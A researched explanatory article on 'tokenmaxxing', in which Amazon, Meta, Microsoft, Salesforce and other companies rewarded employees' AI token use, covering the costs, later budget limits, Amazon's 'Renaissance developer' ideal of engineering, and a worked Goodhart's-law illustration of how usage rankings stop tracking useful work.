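In its internal announcement, Amazon gave a different reason for the closure. It said the dashboard and awards were meant to "create awareness" of how AI could speed up development, and had done so. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were the cheating and the expense. One of them theorized that management wanted to "crack down on incentivizing overconsumption", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

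Treadwell's remarks support that theory, though the announcement may also have been true. A ranking that gets people to try a new tool is useful until most of them have tried it. After that, it mainly encourages people who like to compete. Some employees were sorry to lose the leaderboard, and one said that many comments under the announcement asked for it to come back.

### Did usage count in performance reviews?

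An Amazon spokesperson said that a group of employees had recently built KiroRank and that the "beta dashboard was not a formal or approved tool". The company told Lichtenberg that only some employees had used it. No published account contradicts these statements. Still, the badges appeared in the company's directory, and an employee who saw them there might not have known or cared who had built the ranking.

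It is unclear whether token usage affected people's careers. Amazon told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, and a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the company discouraged managers from using them that way. Several employees believed that managers were monitoring the data anyway, and one said, "Managers are looking at it."

Amazon was describing its policy, while the employees were describing what managers did. In March, the Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told Bansal that "we don't instruct managers to consider AI utilization" when they evaluate people, but managers can consider it without being instructed to. The Wall Street Journal had reported in February that managers considered who was "all-in on AI" when deciding on promotions, and Lisa, a supply chain engineer, told Bansal that the template for promotion documents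 now included a question about how a candidate had used AI.

The account of the employee who cheated after a performance review is the most direct evidence that usage came up in evaluations. It is a single anonymous account, and it is unclear whether the manager had looked at a token count or only had an impression of low use. But once a manager has raised low AI use in a review, an employee has little reason to believe the company's assurance that the number does not matter.

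Reports also differ on whether Amazon tracked usage at all. Mediaweek writes that the company does not mandate teams to use AI tools or track their usage. This could mean that Amazon did no tracking, which would be hard to reconcile with the dashboards that employees described. Business Insider reports more clearly that Amazon lets each team decide how to use AI and how to track that use, while the company measures tokens to understand its costs. This fits the employees' accounts better and would explain why one engineer's manager checked a dashboard daily while another's might never have opened it.

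The engineering leaders' memo in October bore out part of what employees had said, since it connected usage figures with careers.

### The move to normalized deployments

The first reports of KiroRank's closure, in late May, also said that Amazon had adopted a new measure called normalized deployments. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company was now using it instead of token consumption to evaluate the use of AI tools, and it reflected how regularly developers used AI for meaningful code. The reports do not say when Amazon adopted it. The retail division was already tracking weekly deployments per engineer by late April (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams*), so at least some of the necessary data existed before KiroRank closed. Amazon still counted tokens to monitor costs.

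## What is a Renaissance developer?

Terkowitz introduced the October memo by presenting the "Renaissance Developer" as a model for engineers, in contrast to KiroRank, which rewarded them for using AI a lot. Terkowitz linked the phrase to predictions that Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had published eleven months earlier. Vogels describes a developer who understands the business and the people a system serves, and who is responsible for the code even when an AI tool wrote it.

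### Vogels's case for the developer

Vogels publishes technology predictions every year. His predictions for 2026, in All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* (2025), range from companion robots to quantum-safe encryption and include the dawn of the renaissance developer.

Vogels was replying to the claim that AI will make professional programmers obsolete. Programmers heard the same about compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, and the people who ran companies' servers heard it about cloud computing. Vogels argues that both times, software became easier to build, people wanted more of it, and new engineering jobs followed.

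Vogels also argues that AI tools lack context. A model can write code in seconds, but it isn't in the meeting where managers choose between cost and performance. Its code may not reflect that the customer service system must almost never fail, while an internal dashboard can go down during a busy week. He compares the ideal developer to Leonardo da Vinci, who dissected bodies to learn how muscles work and watched birds to imagine flying machines. "You need polymaths like Da Vinci," Vogels said, as Brady (2025) reported in *Amazon CTO's 2026 tech predictions include the dawn of the 'renaissance developer'*.

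The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because growth in the total number of jobs doesn't mean that the same people kept theirs. The cloud is also a less reliable guide if AI is a bigger change than the cloud was, as the memo says.

### The five qualities

In early December 2025, Vogels turned the idea into a list of five qualities at AWS's annual re:Invent conference. It was his last keynote there, after 14 conferences. An automatic transcript posted by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, includes an example of each:

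- Curiosity, which includes a willingness to fail. Vogels compared programming to learning a foreign language. People can study the grammar for years, but they learn by making mistakes in conversation and having someone correct them.
- Thinking in systems. After wolves disappeared from Yellowstone National Park, elk overgrazed the valleys and the rivers began to erode. In software, a program that retries failed requests more often puts extra load on a service that may already be struggling.
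- Communication. Vogels once sorted the parts of Amazon's home page into three tiers. Search and checkout had to work almost all the time, while recommendations could fail a little more often. Engineers could then tell the business what each level of reliability would cost.
- Ownership. If AI-written code at a bank breaks a regulation, the developer cannot blame the tool.
- Being a polymath. The database researcher Jim Gray once walked into the server room of an astronomy project and came out 30 seconds later to say that the database layout was wrong. Gray had heard it in the rattling of the disks. Vogels calls such people "T-shaped", meaning deep in one field and broad across others.

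SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the keynote's rule on ownership as "The work is yours, not that of the tools." Vogels added that good intentions change little without a mechanism. In his example, a customer service agent told Jeff Bezos, before a caller had spoken, that the caller would return a table, because about 70 percent of those tables came back. Everyone at Amazon already wanted customers to receive undamaged furniture, but the problem persisted until Amazon gave its agents a button that took a faulty product off sale and alerted the people responsible. By that standard, the memo's reliance on engineers' "strong ownership" to prevent tokenmaxxing is a good intention without a mechanism.

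At a press briefing during the conference, Vogels said the idea was "actually not about AI" but about how developers adjust when tools take over some of their tasks. Computer Weekly's *Amazon CTO on the dawn of the renaissance developer* reports his example of a chatbot for pregnant women. Dutch users expect direct medical facts, but the same chatbot would fail in Kenya, and Vogels thinks fixing it requires a developer with cultural knowledge. A current model could probably describe the difference if someone asked, so the developer's contribution may be knowing to ask.

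Vogels presented the idea at the DLD conference in January 2026 as *The Renaissance Builder* (2026). In July, in *Amazon's CTO on how developers can ride the AI-powered coding wave* (Nolan, 2026), he said he advises his own engineers to spend one afternoon a week reading a paper or testing a new tool. When hiring, he now values teamwork more than technical fluency, because someone who knows how to learn can pick up a programming language in a month or two.

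### Why specifications matter more

Marc Brooker, a vice president and distinguished engineer at AWS, has worked out more of the reasoning behind this ideal. On the podcast Software Engineering Radio, Brooker described an engineer who spends 70 percent of the time building software, including designs and tests, and 30 percent on everything else. If AI makes the building *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

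1 / (0.3 + 0.7/*s*).

Doubling the speed of building makes the job about 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes it 2.1 times as fast. Even if building took no time, the job would be at most 3.3 times as fast. Brooker concludes that teams have to speed up the other work too, and that good testing matters more.

Much of this work goes into the specification, a written description of what the software should do. Brooker recommends starting with who needs the software and why. The engineer then drafts the specification, perhaps with an AI tool's help, and makes the main design choices. An agent writes the code and the tests, people check whether the result meets the customer's needs, and the engineer revises the specification and repeats the process.

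Amazon's teams began with a looser method, asking an agent for one change after another. The agent often broke an old feature while adding a new one, because it had lost track of an earlier requirement. Brooker compares a specification to having a map instead of turn-by-turn directions. He says teams move faster with a specification, but that Amazon has not done many side-by-side comparisons.

A computer can also test software against its specification. One requirement for a driver that connects programs to an Amazon database was that every connection attempt include an authorization token, in this case a digital credential. A person might test five or six cases, while a property-based testing tool tries thousands or even millions of combinations, looking for one that breaks the rule.

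Swami Sivasubramanian, who leads AWS's agentic AI division, learned the value of this on a trip to India. He told GeekWire that he spent four nights trying to get Kiro to rebuild a piece of infrastructure he had helped write almost 20 years earlier. On the fifth, he realized that the agent had no way to test its own work. After he wrote the right specification and set up a testing environment, Kiro finished in about two hours. He never put the result into use, so the story doesn't show how well the software would have worked for customers.

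Estimates of the time saved can vary widely even within one team. Clare Liguori, a senior principal engineer on Kiro, said in the re:Invent keynote that working from a specification had roughly halved the time needed to build Kiro's notification feature. GeekWire describes a Kiro notification feature that one engineer shipped in a day and a half instead of an estimated four weeks, or about one-thirteenth of the time. If both accounts are about the same feature, at least one of the comparisons is very inaccurate.

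In *Agentic software development hypothesis*, Brooker takes the argument further with the hypothesis that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial. That is the weak form. The strong form requires only a deterministic oracle, a check that reliably shows whether an answer is right and always gives the same verdict. Brooker himself objects that few meaningful tasks have a complete specification and that most oracles aren't deterministic. People therefore still have to decide what they want and what would count as success.

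Some engineers already see their work moving in this direction. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes Annie Vella's research on how 158 professional software engineers use AI. The engineers reported a shift from creating software to verifying it. Vella calls the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which means directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and correcting its mistakes.

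### AWS Emulator and Velocity Labs

AWS Emulator, which Amazon released on 11 November 2026, comes close to meeting Brooker's conditions. It imitates AWS services so that developers can test applications on their own computers. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) says that autonomous agents wrote all of the code and that the team reviewed none of it.

Goldberg, a senior principal engineer at Amazon, began with a weekend experiment. He told Kiro to write tests using AWS's command-line tool, revise them until they passed against the real AWS, and then build an imitation that passed the same tests. After 15 minutes, Kiro had a passable version of a service that sends messages between programs. It built versions of the other services over the weekend. These versions had gaps, but Goldberg's team began using them to test its own software that Monday.

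People chose the project and recognized that it suited agents. Amazon already had formal descriptions of its services that could serve as the specification, and answers could be checked against the live cloud. Turning the experiment into a product took the team much longer than a weekend. Goldberg says building guardrails that kept thousands of agents within set limits required "serious engineering effort".

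Few projects have as good a model to copy as the emulator had in AWS. A team that invents a new way to pay has no finished version to compare its work with, and customers may disagree about how it should work. A bug in an emulator also matters less, because it is more likely to spoil a developer's test than to lose a customer's order. Amazon has published the source code, so outsiders can check how closely the program matches AWS. But they have only Amazon's word that nobody reviewed the code, and they can't tell from the code how much labor went into the guardrails.

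Velocity Labs, a previously unknown AWS team, is an example of speed. Bishop reported on 3 November that the team went from the idea for an open-source AI model to its release in under a week. Outsiders can check the release date, but only Amazon knows when the team had the idea. The schedule suggests that the team could make decisions quickly. It doesn't show how people and agents divided the work, or how much the team reused from earlier projects. In the memo's terms, a release counts as throughput, and the outcome depends on what people do with the model.

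### Who checks the code?

Vogels warned in the keynote about "verification debt". Developers come to understand code as they write it, but when a machine writes it, they have to build that understanding during review. Agents can produce code much faster than anyone can review and understand it.

An engineer from Motorway said at an AWS event in London that the company produces over a million lines of code a month with Kiro, according to ITPro's *As a software developer, you naturally need to have a willingness*. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 16 people.

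Reviews can therefore use up the time that agents save. If Brooker's engineer has 100 hours of work, 70 of them spent building, and AI makes the building four times as fast, the job takes 47.5 hours. If the engineer then needs 20 hours to understand the generated code, the total rises to 67.5 hours. If understanding it takes 52.5 hours, AI saves no time.

Vogels accepts that drawback and wants developers to do more human-to-human reviews. He told ITPro that code reviews "are not going to go away". Brooker values reviews for improving a program's design but is not very optimistic that they prevent bugs. For many programs, though not all, he expects developers to stop reading code, as they stopped reading assembly language, the low-level code that compilers produce. Programmers once checked it by hand, but they got more from reviewing the code they had written themselves.

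The comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, while a model can write different programs from the same specification and sometimes uses features that don't exist. People would need other reasons to trust its code. Brooker's suggestions include property-based tests and a separate agent that reviews the first agent's work.

A second agent may miss the same things as the first. On 1 December 2026, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presented a technique that combines AI with mathematical logic to find rare bugs that Amazon says the most advanced models miss. If Amazon is right, having another model do all the reviews would leave some of these bugs unfound, though a person reading thousands of lines might well miss them too.

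Vogels also expects agents to do more of the checking. Amazon's (2026) summary of his predictions for 2027 describes companies using their own agents to attack new software hundreds or thousands of times before release, which would give security experts more time for work that needs human judgment. None of the five predictions is mainly about developers this time, but this one would change their work considerably.

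### Beginners and experienced engineers

Directing and checking agents takes judgment, which beginners have had less time to acquire. According to AI Engineer's summary of Liguori's talk on a 50-team pilot, running agents in parallel makes reviewing more demanding, particularly for less experienced reviewers.

In *What about juniors?*, Brooker says beginners have an advantage in times of change because they already know they have to learn, while senior engineers may find it hard to admit they are wrong and start again. He thinks junior software engineers have spent unusually long learning their craft away from customers and the business. He wants them to take charge of projects and deadlines much earlier, talk to customers, and carry a pager so that they have to respond when their software fails. They would spend less time practicing programming and more time learning the science behind the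 systems they build.

But people learn some of that science by programming. ayende's *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026* describes developers who don't know which parts of their program run on the company's server and which run on the user's device. Some have exposed secret keys as a result. A beginner with the same gap might not think to write "keep the key on the server" in a specification, or notice that an agent had ignored it. Brooker still wants juniors to engage with the craft, but doesn't say how much practice is enough.

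Vogels has described two ways for junior engineers to learn. In the keynote, he called reviews between senior and junior engineers one of the best ways to pass on knowledge, and said that people still learn the craft from each other. He later told ITPro that AI tools can help juniors understand a large program, so that seniors can spend less time going over code with them. Both can work together if the tool answers routine questions and seniors keep reviewing code with juniors. But a busy team could easily spend the saved time on other work and stop teaching juniors.

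Vogels told Nolan that anxiety about AI displacing junior engineers is mostly noise. He spoke about the pace of new models but gave no hiring figures. Willison (2026) quotes a more detailed argument from a retreat on the future of software development, where participants concluded that juniors are more profitable than ever because AI tools shorten the period when they cost a team more than they contribute. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers who entered the field during the long hiring boom and may not have learned the fundamentals.

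Senior developers at the retreat were optimistic about their future, which they expected to involve more architecture and less detailed coding. Fowler wryly noted in an earlier issue of *Fragments* that such optimism was fitting for a gathering of senior developers. The Pragmatic Engineer also suggests that demand for staff engineers, one rank above senior, could grow as agents write more code. These are informed opinions, and employers may decide differently.

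### Wider jobs and the same number of people

Sivasubramanian told GeekWire that teams of six to eight can now complete projects that once needed 30 to 40 people. In his division, the same number of people pursue a "bigger charter". Product managers write code, and engineers make product decisions.

Amazon Quick's desktop app, which searches a user's email, documents and other workplace software, came out of this way of working. According to All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), an employee named Thomas stayed up all night building the first prototype with Kiro. Colleagues saw it the next day, and within hours several had taken charge of different parts. GeekWire gives Sivasubramanian a larger role in starting the project and reports that the team released the app after three months. In both accounts, people chose their own work and acted quickly, which Vogels would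 call ownership.

A forum essay, *every engineer a manager*, observes that companies now ask engineers to think about customers' needs and drive business results, which used to be the work of leaders. An engineering manager who blogs as genxjamerican (2026) describes a similar change in *AI Is the Latest Pretext for Role Destruction in Tech*. After a 2025 reorganization, the manager went from supervising 7 engineers to 12 while also covering the duties of eliminated jobs. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a broader role can simply mean more work.

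Brooker argues that broader jobs are better for engineers' careers. In his experience, careers most often stall when engineers fail to engage with customers, economics, people or technology, or can't handle all of these at once. He thinks juniors who are comfortable expanding their scope needn't worry, but sees a "less clear path" for those who want to take well-defined tasks from a list. After Amazon's recent layoffs, some engineers may accept a broader role mainly to keep their job. Brooker does not discuss in his essay whether they should be paid more for it.

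## How did other companies reward AI use, and what did it cost?

Several other technology companies had counterparts to Amazon's KiroRank. Some were rankings that employees built for fun, and others were official targets that could affect employees' jobs or bonuses. Several companies changed their rules during 2026, usually after seeing their AI bills.

### Meta's leaderboard and its official policy

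Meta made AI use an official expectation first. In 2025, its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" of staff from the following year. The policy was fully active by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Some divisions also set numerical targets. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* reports that one wanted 65 percent of its engineers to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI. Another aimed for 50 to 80 percent AI-assisted code, although a senior manager there said, "We are not tracking this via metrics."

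One Meta employee created the leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which was named after Anthropic's Claude. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it tracked more than 85,000 employees and displayed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Meta had a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Parekh reports in *Meta steps back from AI 'tokenmaxxing'* that The Information saw a copy of the dashboard, so the figure is fairly well sourced. It averages about 700 million tokens per employee, roughly what one agent uses in a week of nonstop work, by Ege Erdil's estimate. The top user had 281 billion, about 400 times the average. The company's total later reached 73.7 trillion.

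The cost is much less certain. Orosz estimated $900 million for the month at Anthropic's list prices, and thought discounts might reduce it to somewhere above $100 million. The $900 million works out to about $15 per million tokens. Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, which came to more than $1.4 million for that person. At that rate, the company's total would be about $300 million. Even that could be too high, because the $5 rate doesn't account for the lower price of cached input.

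Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many developers ran an internal agent with little or no result. They said people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. One engineer linked some outages to careless AI-generated code.

The leaderboard closed within two days of The Information's report on 6 April. A notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra usage all along because it would produce records of engineers working with AI, which could help train Meta's own coding model. That is only a suspicion, but Meta does want training data from its engineers. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that Meta later had them create coding tasks to train its assistant, MetaCode.

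### Dashboards and minimums at Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026. Orosz reports that some of the company's most senior engineers ranked in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Some vice presidents made the top 20 despite spending most of the day in meetings. These people may have been able to build software again with agents, or they may have wanted to set an example.

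Other Microsoft dashboards tracked how much code AI wrote. If managers could still see the totals, removing the leaderboard would not reassure the engineer who wasted tokens for fear of seeming to use too little AI.

Salesforce, which sells business software, set a minimum amount it expected its engineers to spend on AI tools. An engineer there told Orosz that a desktop widget showed people their own spending and the minimum, which in early April was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even when nobody has more work to do.

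The company also had monthly maximums of $250 and $170, but an engineer could exceed them by pressing a button. Some engineering divisions had just removed these limits to "remove any friction". All of this comes from Orosz's reporting, and the details of the targets appear to come from a single engineer.

### Coinbase's ultimatum and Shopify's "slop grenades"

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made AI use a condition of employment. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in August 2025 that chief executive Brian Armstrong had given employees a week to start using AI coding assistants. Engineers who had not started had to explain why to Armstrong on a Saturday, and he fired those who had no good reason. *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) adds that AI generated 33 percent of Coinbase's new code and that the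 goal was 50 percent by the end of September.

A company can reach that sort of goal without getting any more done. If people write 600 lines of code and AI writes 300, AI's share is one-third. If the AI then takes 600 lines to do the same work it did in 300, its share rises to half.

Shopify rewarded AI use with praise, openly celebrating its heaviest token users in 2025. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, but token spending still appears on employees' internal profiles. Orosz thinks the company largely avoided tokenmaxxing because of its conversations with heavy users and its automatic cut-offs.

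Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, who had told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation", said in September 2026 that some of them were producing "slop grenades". Osmonbekov describes these as AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work to review. A token dashboard would not show that extra work. If an employee generated a long email for a few cents and 20 people each spent ten minutes reading it, the company would lose more than three hours of their time.

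### The case for heavy use

Luria's argument that people rarely change their habits without an incentive applies to all these companies. Even Orosz, who sees few rational reasons to reward tokenmaxxing, credits Shopify's dashboard with getting developers to try AI tools when the tools were weaker. Early experiments also tend to look wasteful. An engineer who tries an agent on ten kinds of task and finds it helps with three may have spent most of the tokens on failures, but can keep using the agent for those three for years.

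Companies also have reason to tolerate large AI bills when their engineers are highly paid. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and got five to ten times as much done. He called this "easy money" and wanted "no limit" on it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, and Fernholz told WBUR that Huang was "selling right now".

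A simple sum can test these claims. Suppose an engineer's work is worth what the employer pays for it, *S* dollars a year, and the tokens cost *T*. The tokens pay for themselves if they raise the value of the engineer's work by at least the fraction

*g* = *T*/*S*.

The table applies this to four levels of spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) gives two of them, Uber's monthly cap per employee and the payments company Ramp's estimate of what the most enthusiastic AI adopters spend per employee.

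| Tokens per month | Tokens per year | Gain needed at $500,000 a year | Gain needed at $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 (Salesforce's minimum) | $2,040 | 0.4% | 1% |
| $1,500 (Uber's cap) | $18,000 | 3.6% | 9% |
| $7,500 (Ramp's estimate) | $90,000 | 18% | 45% |
| $20,833 (Huang's figure) | $250,000 | 50% | 125% |

Moderate spending is easy to justify. An engineer who earns $500,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $250 an hour, so $18,000 of tokens would pay for themselves by saving 72 hours a year, or less than an hour and a half a week. Huang's figure is much harder to justify for an engineer who earns $200,000, whose output would have to more than double.

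If the numbers are right, Bosworth's engineer easily passes the test, because the employer pays as much as it would for two engineers and gets the work of at least five. But in the quoted remarks, Bosworth doesn't explain how he measured productivity or what he compared it with. His best engineer was probably ahead of colleagues before using any tokens. If someone goes from three times the average output to six times, the tokens have only doubled that person's work.

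Even if a company's token spending is profitable overall, that doesn't justify removing the limit on it. If the first $50,000 of tokens adds $300,000 of value and the next $200,000 adds $100,000, the company makes a profit of $150,000. It would have made $250,000 by stopping after the first $50,000.

### The bills that changed minds

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear relationship between higher AI spending and successful products, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. This case is well sourced because Uber's own executives described it. Uber spent about three times as fast as planned, but the plan may have been too low, and the reports don't give the budget in dollars.

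ServiceNow, another business software company, also used up its annual budget for Anthropic's tools in the first few months of the year. Its chief information officer, Kellie Romack, said the rapid cost increases were hard to manage, The State of Brand reports.

In a June memo to about 6,000 employees, Meta warned that its own AI use was on track to cost billions of dollars in 2026. The Information reported the warning from the memo itself, so it is better evidence than any outside estimate based on list prices. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes a blog, puts Salesforce's spending on Anthropic tokens at $300 million, which is much weaker evidence.

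Small amounts per person also add up. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), Bain & Company consultant Jue Wang gave the example of 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month. That comes to $4 million a month. Wang said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At that rate, the monthly bill would reach $32 million in six months.

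The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that the price per token had fallen by about 98 percent since late 2022, while companies' AI bills had tripled. If both figures describe the same customers, those customers were buying about 150 times as many tokens.

The most famous AI bill is also the most poorly sourced. On 28 May, Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reported that a company had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. The only source was an unnamed consultant who did not identify the client. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) attributed the spending to a client who was a chief financial officer, and reported that Anthropic was on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue. That averages about $4.2 billion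 a month, so this one customer would have supplied around 12 percent of a month's revenue.

At $5 per million tokens, $500 million buys 100 trillion tokens, more than Meta's employees had used at the peak of Claudeonomics. The story could still be true, since output tokens cost more and the company may have been very large. But Anthropic lets administrators set spending limits for each user and the whole organization (ProPakistani, 2026), so several people would have had to overlook a huge and growing bill.

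The story also changed as people repeated it. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that Amazon had "famously disclosed" a $500 million loss in one month as agents ran out of control, but Axios had not named Amazon. Three months later, in the same magazine, Osmonbekov correctly attributed the loss to an unnamed company.

### Could padding inflate the demand for data centers?

Companies that sell tokens earn revenue even from the tokens their customers waste. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from just under $400 billion in 2025. They told investors that customers were using their AI chips as fast as the companies could install them. If some of that use is waste, investors may be overestimating the real demand.

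Luria worried about employees' incentive to pad their AI use and about what he called "circular activity", in which large technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. Roytburg reports that nearly half of Amazon's profits in a recent quarter came from the rising value of Anthropic, in which Amazon is an investor. The two problems could reinforce each other. If employees pad their use of a supplier's model, the supplier's revenue rises, their employer's stake in it may become more valuable, and more data centers appear necessary.

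Luria did not say this effect was large. He thought the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, running at more than $70 billion a year, came from real economic activity, and he did not believe that the biggest technology companies supplied a disproportionate share of it.

To estimate the effect, an outsider would need to know how many tokens these companies' employees use, what the companies pay for them, and how many are used only to inflate usage figures. The estimate would also depend on whether forecasts of data center demand include internal use, and whether the chips would otherwise have served paying customers or sat idle.

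As a rough illustration, Orosz's estimates for Meta of $100 million and $900 million a month would come to $1.2 billion and $10.8 billion a year, or about 2 and 15 percent of the two AI companies' $70 billion in revenue. If a fifth of Meta's tokens were padding, which is only an assumption, that padding would account for 0.3 to 3 percent of the revenue. Some of the tokens may also have come from other suppliers. Padding that began within a few months would distort growth rates more than totals, and investors often base their forecasts on growth.

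A fall in spending is also hard to interpret. An index of the average price customers pay per million tokens more than doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell for seven trading days in a row in June, according to 卜's Chinese financial news article *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了*. Customers may have wanted less AI, or they may have used just as much on cheaper models. The investment firm Citadel saw a shift toward cheaper models.

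### Budgets and new rules by late 2026

Many companies responded to their AI bills by limiting use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' AI use. The Next Web reported that Adobe, Atlassian and Citi had also restricted AI use or made spending more visible.

In May, Microsoft canceled most of the Claude Code licenses in the group that includes Windows and told engineers to switch to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool by the end of June. The change reduced Microsoft's bill from an outside supplier and moved its staff onto a product from GitHub, which it owns.

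Since July, each Microsoft division has also had an "AI token budget target". 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* first reported the email in which Jay Parikh, an executive vice president, told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". The Next Web calls the budgets caps, but the guidelines quoted in TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (2026) describe them as targets and set no amount for individuals. According to the guidelines, many engineers spend from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a month. Parikh also made a cheaper model the default, but said the company wanted "more impact per token" rather than fewer tokens.

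Coinbase still doesn't cap its developers' spending. It shows how much each of them uses, and Armstrong has added the condition that "the more you spend on AI, the more impact we expect." Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* reports that the company also chose cheaper Chinese models as defaults. According to The Decoder, Coinbase automatically picks a model for each request and has raised the share of requests served from the cache from 5 to 60 percent. If the same rise applied to input tokens at Claude Opus 5.5's rates, it would cut the input bill by more than half, before storage fees, without reducing the token count.

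Meta has changed its stated policy the most. In a June memo, it announced a central dashboard called AI Gateway, with alerts for unusual spending, and token budgets from 2027. In early September, it told engineers that it would not use token counts or adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. New review guidance says that results "can be supported by AI or other means", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

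A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. That is hard to reconcile with making "AI-driven impact" a core expectation, unless Meta judged only the impact and not how much employees used AI. In July, about two dozen employees sued Meta over its May layoffs, Drecksler (2026) reports. They say usage metrics penalized people on medical or parental leave, who had no way to raise their numbers. Meta denies the allegations.

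Meanwhile, Meta was encouraging, but not requiring, its staff to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that reportedly uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Employees said their token use was still rising.

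## Why do usage measures fail when they become targets?

Staff at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce found ways to use more tokens without doing more useful work. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, after central banks encountered it with measures of money.

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so many set a target for a measure of the money supply, usually the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a banking blog, Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and a property boom explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets.

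At a conference in Sydney that July, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists his conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He meant the law as a joke and had only limited evidence for it, but later research gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, also from the bank, cites a 1985 comparison of developed economies that found the targeted measure in each country behaved differently from that country's other measures.

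The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's account also covers the people who set the target. They may overlook manipulation because they want to show that they have met it. A manager whose own team has to reach 80 percent AI adoption has little reason to check what the team's agents do overnight.

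### Five engineers and a ranking

Suppose five engineers use AI in proportion to the value they produce. Their company then starts ranking them by token use, and three of them run agents on useless tasks.

| Engineer | Value produced | Tokens before | Useless tokens added | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
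| E | 5 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 150 | 110 | 260 |

Before the ranking, the correlation between tokens and value is 1, the highest possible. To find it afterwards, take each engineer's distance from the average of 52 tokens, multiply it by the same engineer's distance from the average value of 3, and add up the results:

(18 × −2) + (−32 × −1) + (18 × 0) + (−12 × 1) + (8 × 2) = 0

The correlation is now exactly zero. The company pays for 73 percent more tokens and gets the same value. Engineer A, who produces the least, is tied for first, while D, the second most productive, has dropped to fourth.

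The top of the ranking is even more misleading. Among the three heaviest users, the correlation is about −0.87, so more tokens go with less value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that, among the highest scorers, the correlation between a measure and its goal can fall to around zero ("weak Goodhart") or below it ("strong Goodhart"). This can happen even if nobody cheats, because selecting the highest scores also selects the cases where the measure most overstates the goal. On a token ranking, such a case might be someone whose agent got stuck in a loop.

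A strong correlation doesn't rule out waste, however. If each of the five engineers had added 22 useless units, the total would still be 260 and the correlation still perfect. A company that checked only the correlation would miss all 110 wasted units.

### When one task counts and another doesn't

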